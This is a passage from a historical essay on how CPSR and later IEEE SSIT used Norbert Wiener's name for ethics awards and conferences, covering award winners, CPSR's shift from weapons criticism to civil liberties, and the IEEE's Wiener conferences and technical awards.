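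MIT was involved because two researchers from its Lincoln Laboratory had worked on the review that Postol called fraudulent, though he said he was not accusing them of misconduct. Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, examined their part for the Defense Department. He found that the sensor had never reached its proper operating temperature and that the reviewers should have discussed this. But they had written for about ten readers, and people involved in the test already knew about the problem. The reviewers had also analyzed only 17 seconds of data when about seven more were usable. In those seven seconds the software still picked the warhead, but the probability it gave one decoy rose sharply. Some critics thought the software would have chosen the decoy in a longer analysis. Godfrey attributed the choice of 17 seconds to professional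 judgment. MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges* reported that the department found all six allegations unsubstantiated and that MIT cleared both researchers.

Godfrey's investigation did not cover the contractors, so it did not determine whether TRW had deceived the government. Schwartz and Postol were right that the companies had described the test too favorably. CPSR credited them with uncovering "false claims", a stronger conclusion than GAO or the Defense Department later reached.

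### Schneier and Chapman

CPSR praised Schneier in 2008 for designing encryption methods and explaining cryptography to a wide audience, but it "particularly" applauded his social and political work. CPSR's vice president, Fyodor Vaskovich, said in the announcement that Schneier fought to keep America from giving in to a culture of fear. Vaskovich singled out the phrase "security theater", which Schneier had coined for government measures that cost a lot and look impressive but do little for security. CPSR's criticism of SDI was similar, in that experts told the public that a costly system would not protect it. CPSR presented the award at a conference called "Technology in Wartime".

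The 2013 award went to Chapman, who had died in 2010. He had been a medic in the Army Special Forces before becoming CPSR's first executive director. In the group's newsletter he warned that "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war" would bring only more disaster, and he co-edited a book on whether computers would work in battle. He later wrote a technology column that ran in more than 200 newspapers and websites, and in 1995 he helped win a grant for the first public internet stations in Austin, Texas.

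Doug Schuler, a longtime CPSR member, announced Chapman's award and CPSR's dissolution in the same notice, Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*. He quoted Rotenberg, who said Chapman had made people ask of a technology not just "Is it cool?" but also whether it made life better or more just.

### How CPSR described Wiener

In 1998, CPSR credited Wiener with making technology understandable to a wide audience and opening public discussion of what computers could do. It added that he especially wanted to avoid "a mystification of the possibilities for computers", which it blamed on unrealistic optimism. The 2008 announcement repeated most of this description almost word for word but left out the sentence about mystification. CPSR may have cut it only to shorten the text, though it would have suited Schneier, who had become known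 for attacking exaggerated claims for security technology.

The sentence in the 1998 release captures only one side of Wiener, his worry about hype. In his 1960 paper he also warned against underestimating machines, because a program that learns can act in ways its makers did not foresee.

In 2013, Schuler quoted the passage of the 1960 paper in which Wiener asks scientists to keep re-examining their belief that science serves the ends they care about, and to "exert the full strength of our imagination" in looking ahead. He left out the paper's warning about machine purposes, although elsewhere in the notice he mentioned AI in battle management and called cheap drones a pressing concern. CPSR did not mention Wiener's refusal of weapons work or his letter to the autoworkers in any of the three descriptions. It presented him as someone who explained technology and thought ahead about its effects,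 which is accurate but makes him seem much less troublesome to employers and governments than he was.

### From limiting computers to spreading them

*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces how CPSR changed between 1981 and 1992, using archives and interviews with seven leading members. CPSR began as a mailing list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Members argued early on about whether to tell people that computerized weapons were wrong or only that they would not work. Brian Smith, the first president, favored technical arguments. In 1984 he, Ornstein and Lucy Suchman, another founding member, wrote that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and that for this reason nobody should use them for decisions that could have devastating consequences. This warning is closer to Wiener's 1960 paper than any of CPSR's later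 descriptions of him.

The end of the Cold War deprived CPSR of its main subject just as its money ran out. Its paying membership fell from a peak of 3,100 in 1988–89 to 2,100 by 1991. In 1990 the new EFF, with help from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and an anonymous donor, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on online civil liberties. The donation, the largest in CPSR's history, probably saved it from financial collapse. CPSR had drifted into the subject in the mid-1980s, when its newsletter editors wanted variety and received good articles about it.

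Finn and DuPont describe the change along three axes. The first, which they call standpoint, is what gave CPSR the right to speak. Early members relied on their expert knowledge of computers and stood outside the mainstream of their profession, while the later organization relied more on law and politics and became established in Washington. The second runs from professional choice to lobbying. CPSR started by asking what work its members should do and by educating the public, but later mainly tried to persuade officials. The third runs from "substantivism", the view that a technology has values built into it and shapes society accordingly, to "instrumentalism", the view that technology is a tool people can design for good ends. Finn and DuPont think instrumentalism left CPSR poorly equipped to criticize companies that claimed good intentions.

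Some founders objected at the time. In 1991 Terry Winograd complained that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". He suggested splitting the organization in two. Ornstein did not see how CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of these problems.

The awards changed later than the organization did. CPSR honored Ornstein and Gould in the year Ornstein objected, and gave its first award for privacy or encryption in 1996, after the EFF money was gone. The grant may have started the work, but it cannot by itself explain the five awards for privacy and civil liberties.

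Many of the later awards fit Finn and DuPont's account. Rotenberg was a lawyer who ran CPSR's Washington office and lobbied officials, and Steinhardt worked on privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union. The awards for access, open standards and free software all went to people who wanted more or better computing, whereas the early CPSR had wanted less computing in weapons. Zimmermann fits only in part. He offered a technical solution to a political problem, as an instrumentalist would, but he acted by personal choice and at legal risk, not through lobbying.

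The 2001 award hardly fits the themes of privacy, access and the internet. Schwartz used expert knowledge to argue that a weapons system did not work and lost her job for it, much as early CPSR members had risked contracts and careers. Neumann's work on computer failures and Schneier's criticism of security theater also continue CPSR's older style of argument.

These cases also show a weakness in Finn and DuPont's axis from substantivism to instrumentalism. If a critic mainly objects that software contains errors, better software would answer the objection. Schwartz's complaint was of this kind, as was much of what CPSR said about SDI, so the early CPSR was perhaps less substantivist than Finn and DuPont suggest. Their other two axes hold up better. The awards also show that CPSR kept admiring the older kind of expert long after its own work had changed.

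### Why CPSR dissolved

Schuler announced CPSR's dissolution by email on May 7, 2013. He tentatively suggested that CPSR was closing because hundreds if not thousands of organizations now worked on the problems it had raised, and because the age of membership organizations was apparently over. He suspected their decline was "not necessarily a good thing" and said he would welcome another group as broad as CPSR. He called Chapman's the last award, but SSIT later revived it.

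The general decline of membership groups explains only part of this, because by 1991, as the threat of nuclear war receded, CPSR had lost a third of its peak membership. CPSR also helped create some of the organizations that took over its work. In 1994 it jointly launched the Electronic Privacy Information Center under Rotenberg, which gave the privacy campaign that had kept CPSR busy after the Cold War its own organization. By 1995 CPSR was down to 1,800 members.

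## The IEEE conferences on Wiener and the award under the IEEE

Thirteen months after CPSR announced that it was dissolving, the IEEE held a conference in Boston called "Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century". It ran from June 24 to 26, 2014, 120 years after Wiener's birth and 50 years after his death. SSIT was one of ten organizations that sponsored or supported it. The others included the IEEE's societies for control systems and for systems, man, and cybernetics, as well as the International Center for Information Ethics.

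IEEE's call for papers, *Understanding technology's future* (2013), invited work on current developments of Wiener's research, his foresight about today's technology, and memories of his life. The technical topics included fuzzy sets, whose members can belong only partly, and Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles in a fluid. The social topics included information ethics, robots and the future of work, and cyber warfare. The call did not mention Wiener's refusal of weapons work. A paper on it would have fitted under several topics, but the organizers mostly presented Wiener as having foreseen the future. An engineers' association can celebrate his foresight more easily than his habit of turning down military and corporate work.

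SSIT's magazine printed shortened versions of the main talks in its *Special Issue on 2014 Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century* (2015) and posted them online in 2017. According to the issue's editorial, *21CW* (2017), many speakers addressed Wiener's focus on the social impact of technology.

### What the keynote speakers took from Wiener

The anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson knew Wiener when she was a child and remembered a strange-looking man who would turn up without warning at a neighbor's summer home, talk at length about some new idea, and then disappear. In her keynote, she argued that people had kept the gadgets that came from cybernetics but lost its main lesson, that people are parts of larger living systems. Such systems can correct themselves up to a point, but they can also die. Her main example was the climate. She said engineers were offering a patchwork of proposals, but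 the problem required people all over the world to change how they behaved and dealt with each other. She thought this called for a new ethics, because nobody can judge an action properly with an oversimplified idea of its effects.

Wiener would probably have agreed with that last point, but he wrote mostly about people with special knowledge, while Bateson was talking about everyone. Her approach suits climate change, which no group of experts could stop by withholding its work. It is less useful to an engineer deciding whether to take a particular job.

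Andrew Pickering, a sociologist who has written a book on cybernetics, wanted to revive the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York from 1946 to 1953 where engineers, anthropologists and mathematicians developed cybernetics together. The published version of his keynote, *The Next Macy Conference* (2017), does not discuss Wiener. Pickering thought a new series needed a new common theme and proposed "unknowability", the idea that some systems are too complex and change too much for anyone to understand fully. In his view, people who assume that the world is knowable try to command it, and this was failing more and more often, for example with global warming and insurgencies. He wanted people to explore such systems and adapt to what they found, an alternative he called "Grace vs coercion".

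Unlike Pickering, Wiener concluded from the unpredictability of learning machines that people should get the purpose right before starting one. Pickering's approach only works if people have time to notice a mistake and can survive it. That may be true of managing a forest, but not of a machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles.

Bruce Schneier, who had won CPSR's award in 2008, spoke about surveillance. He had helped the Guardian analyze documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013. The first story from those documents revealed that the NSA was collecting the cell phone records of every American. The government replied that it collected "only metadata", meaning the numbers, dates, times and lengths of calls, not what people said.

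Schneier answered this with a thought experiment. If you hire a detective to eavesdrop on someone, he will plant bugs and report the person's conversations. If you ask him to put the person under surveillance, he will report where the person went, who they spoke to, what they read and what they bought, all of which is metadata. Schneier granted that what people say can matter more when a government is watching one person, but he thought metadata was far more useful for watching a whole population.

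He also described a Stanford experiment that used the phone metadata of about 500 volunteers. One volunteer had called neurology groups, a specialty pharmacy and a hotline for a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis. Another had contacted locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop within three weeks, and Schneier concluded that this person was growing marijuana at home. Such guesses can be wrong, since people also make calls for sick relatives, and that is a concern if officials act on them. Schneier quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, as saying "We kill people based on metadata."

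Schneier's published talk does not mention Wiener either. The magazine's editors linked the two men through Wiener's remark about arming our enemies, but the link is loose because Wiener was writing about weapons secrets. His remark fits better with Schneier's work in the 1990s against giving the government a way to recover encryption keys, since criminals and foreign spies might gain the same access.

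Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, who wrote a biography of Wiener, dealt with his ethics most directly. They imagined that today he would love the artificial limbs descended from a prototype he had worked on, hate cyber crime, and be in conflict with every military over its growing reliance on intelligent weapons that make tragic errors. They said his only solution was for scientists and engineers to take more moral and social responsibility and to use new technology to benefit all humankind, not for profit or power. They also wrote that he had urged other scientists to join him in refusing weapons work, which goes a little further than his 1947 letter, where he left the decision to them.

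They summarized Wiener's last book as a warning that intelligent technology needs perfect programming and tireless human oversight. Without these, he wrote, it would be "a two-edged sword, and sooner or later it will cut you deep". Their summary omits the problem from his 1960 paper that even a tireless overseer may be too slow.

Conway and Siegelman also thought that Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment was starting to come true. They relied on the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who had reported that technology was destroying jobs faster than it created them. The forecast did not come true in the years that followed, when US unemployment fell from about 6 percent at the time of the conference to under 4 percent in 2019. But AI can now do far more of the routine mental work that Wiener had in mind, so the 2010s are weak evidence about what will happen next.

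### Papers on mastery and on brain-computer interfaces

Doug Hill, a journalist who studies the history and philosophy of technology, traced Wiener's ethics to his belief in uncertainty. In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017), he noted that at age ten Wiener wrote "The Theory of Ignorance", a paper arguing that nobody can be certain of anything. Hill placed him among the thinkers who hold that people will never fully control nature, events or each other, and who form what the philosopher Langdon Winner called a "counter-tradition to the dream of mastery".

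Hill argued that everything is connected, so any action has effects beyond those intended. A technology can therefore go wrong even if its engineers are responsible and honest. Speed makes this worse, and Hill gave the example of the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American stock averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes in a chain reaction later blamed on trading programs. People also can't simply give up technologies that have got out of control, because civilization now depends on them. Hill concluded that efforts to change the world need a good deal of caution and humility.

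This is a good account of Wiener's warning about machine purposes, but it explains his refusal of weapons work much less well. Wiener withheld his paper in 1947 because he thought he knew what guided missiles would do, and someone who took Hill's uncertainty seriously might have hesitated to be so sure. Hill does stress what Wiener lost through his refusals, and he calls Wiener "a genuinely heroic figure" for accepting that loss.

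In *Securing the exocortex*, the engineers Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2014) tried to apply Wiener's ethics to the exocortex, a new kind of wearable or implanted computer that supports a person's thinking. They studied brain-computer interfaces, which use signals from the nervous system to control something else, such as a wheelchair or a game. Researchers had already shown that "brain spyware" could extract private information through devices worn outside the skull. Marketers could use this information, and others could use it to manipulate or coerce people. The paper treats defense against such spyware as a problem in communication theory, similar to hiding information in a message.

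For their ethical analysis, Bonaci and colleagues used a procedure that they called Wiener's methodology in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). The first step is to identify an ethical problem or opportunity that a technology creates. The next is to try to handle it with existing policies and precedents, clarifying any policies that are vague when applied to the new case. It is necessary to look further only if that is not enough. This procedure closely matches the method that Terrell Bynum reconstructed from Wiener's books, so the engineers were relying on Bynum's interpretation as much as on Wiener's own work.

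Bonaci and colleagues concluded that designers should build safety, security, privacy and usability into these devices from the start. They admitted that the devices were still too limited to be a critical concern, but argued that this was the right time to act. Hackers had already shown that they could take over insulin pumps and pacemakers remotely, and nobody wants to have to secure a brain implant after it is in use. The advice is sensible and comes early enough to make a difference, but Bonaci and colleagues assumed that someone should build the devices. Wiener also asked who would control them once they were built. An employer could still use a secure interface to monitor workers' attention.

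### The later meetings

The second conference took place in Melbourne from July 13 to 15, 2016, with the theme "Thinking Machines in the Physical World". Arthur Winston, a former IEEE president who had chaired the Boston program committee, could not attend but sent a welcome address. Much of it was affectionate anecdotes about Wiener's absent-mindedness, but Winston also described Wiener's opposition to nuclear weapons and his refusal of government-funded projects. This refusal set Wiener apart at MIT, where, Winston recalled, contracts covered half of the running costs.

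Winston was less worried about jobs than Conway and Siegelman had been. He said that smart machines had eliminated some jobs but that other jobs had largely replaced them, often at lower wages. He was more worried about war. He quoted an Army roboticist who saw no reason to send soldiers into first contact with an enemy when a machine could go, and he warned that machines might eventually wage war on humans. He concluded that "Machines have to be controlled," but did not say who should control them or whether engineers should decline to build some of them.

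The third conference took place online in July 2021, with hosts in Chennai, India. Schneier spoke again, as he announced in his blog post *Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century*. Paul Pangaro, the president of the American Society for Cybernetics, gave the keynote *Wiener + Macy Meetings + AI = Piloting a New Course*. He argued that people now lived in the world of dehumanizing automation that Wiener had feared, and that they had plenty of "know-how" about digital machines but had neglected what Wiener called "know-what", the question of what their purposes should be. Pangaro was working on a revival of the Macy conferences, much as Pickering had proposed in Boston. He ended his abstract with Wiener's line about good and evil knocking at the door, which Neumann had read out in 1997. Pangaro at least discussed purposes alongside the line, but he proposed conversation among disciplines as the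 remedy and did not mention anyone refusing work.

SSIT next planned a one-day symposium on the future of work at Purdue University in Indiana on May 18, 2023. The newsletter IEEE SSIT (2023) described it as a discussion-based workshop before the society's ethics conference. The symposium was the first meeting in the series to center on Wiener's concern for workers.

The series has had trouble continuing. In April 2023, SSIT was looking for hosts for a 2025 conference, according to its newsletter, and by November 2024 it was looking for hosts for 2027 (IEEE SSIT, 2024). SSIT and the American Society for Cybernetics scheduled a meeting for May 2025, but it is unclear whether it took place. SSIT's news from the fall of 2026 covers several other conferences and an "Ethics Week", but no new meeting on Wiener.

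### How SSIT changed the Wiener Award

After CPSR closed, some of its former members helped SSIT take over the Wiener Award. SSIT's award page thanks them and invites them to keep nominating candidates and reviewing nominations. The award now recognizes "an exceptional contribution or outstanding career" in the social implications of technology. SSIT considers contributions to its goals in academia, industry and public service, as well as a person's own work and impact. Only individuals and teams of up to three people can win, which would have excluded the Internet Engineering Task Force, the free software movement and the Institute for Global Communications, all of which CPSR honored.

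Neither SSIT's criteria nor CPSR's published descriptions call for dissent or personal risk, but CPSR's members often chose people who had taken a risk or quit something, including Parnas, Zimmermann and Schwartz. The larger change in the wording is that SSIT's criteria do not mention the public, whose awareness CPSR had wanted to raise, so a scholar could now win for research that only other scholars read. SSIT does add that the award is a reminder of "what each individual can do to make this a better world", which could include whistle-blowers but does not single them out.

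Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, became the first winner under SSIT at the online conference in July 2021. SSIT honored him "for leadership in raising awareness on adverse societal consequences of computing and communication technologies". This citation is very close to Wiener's duty to inform the public and to CPSR's old description of the award.

Vardi's view of responsibility is rather different from Wiener's. In a 2019 column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine he had edited for years, he denied that computing was having an ethical crisis. He argued that societies had made driving safer mainly through laws and regulations rather than ethics training for drivers, and that people who dislike companies that make money from surveillance should regulate them. In 2022 he was more critical of his own profession, complaining that it hardly discussed its relationship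 with such companies. In his earlier argument he put most of the burden on lawmakers, but Wiener had also seen that individual refusal was not enough, which is why he went to the unions.

IEEE SSIT's *Dr. Guru Madhavan Receives Norbert Wiener Award from SSIT* (2023) reports the next award, which the society's president presented at a gala dinner that October. Madhavan is a senior director of programs at the National Academy of Engineering in Washington. The citation praises his "exemplary leadership and outreach" on the social implications of engineering "at the nexus of business, academia and government". It is hard to find anything in it that an employer or a government would object to. Wiener had resigned from the National Academy of Sciences, the sister body of Madhavan's employer. But Madhavan may well do more good from inside such an institution than an outsider could, and explaining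 technology to officials is useful work.

SSIT calls the award annual, but its list of winners ends with Madhavan. The society gave its distinguished service award in November 2026, but its news from that fall does not mention a new Wiener Award winner.

### The IEEE's technical awards named for Wiener

Two other IEEE societies give awards named for Wiener, and neither award concerns his ethics. The IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society's *IEEE Norbert Wiener Award* recognizes research in systems science and engineering, human-machine systems or cybernetics. Its first listed winner is Andrew Sage in 1980, seven years before CPSR honored Parnas. Jacek Zurada won in 2025 for work that included the theory of neural networks as learning systems. The citation is entirely about the theory, although Wiener had warned about learning machines in 1960.

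The IEEE Signal Processing Society gives an award for sustained technical, industrial or educational contributions, which it now calls the Norbert Wiener Lifetime Achievement Award (IEEE Signal Processing Society, 2026). Its list of winners, the *Norbert Wiener Society Award*, goes back to 1967 and includes earlier honors such as the Pioneer in Speech Communication Award. Citations up to 2018 are for work on speech, images, filters and data compression, and sometimes for service to the society. Signal processing owes a great deal to Wiener's wartime theory of prediction, so the award honors a line of research that began as weapons work, which Wiener later refused to do.

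The technical awards, which honor Wiener's mathematics, have been given much more steadily than SSIT's award. The Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society lists nine named winners from 2014 to 2025, while SSIT lists two. Money may be part of the reason, because an endowment pays for the technical award's $5,000 prize each time.
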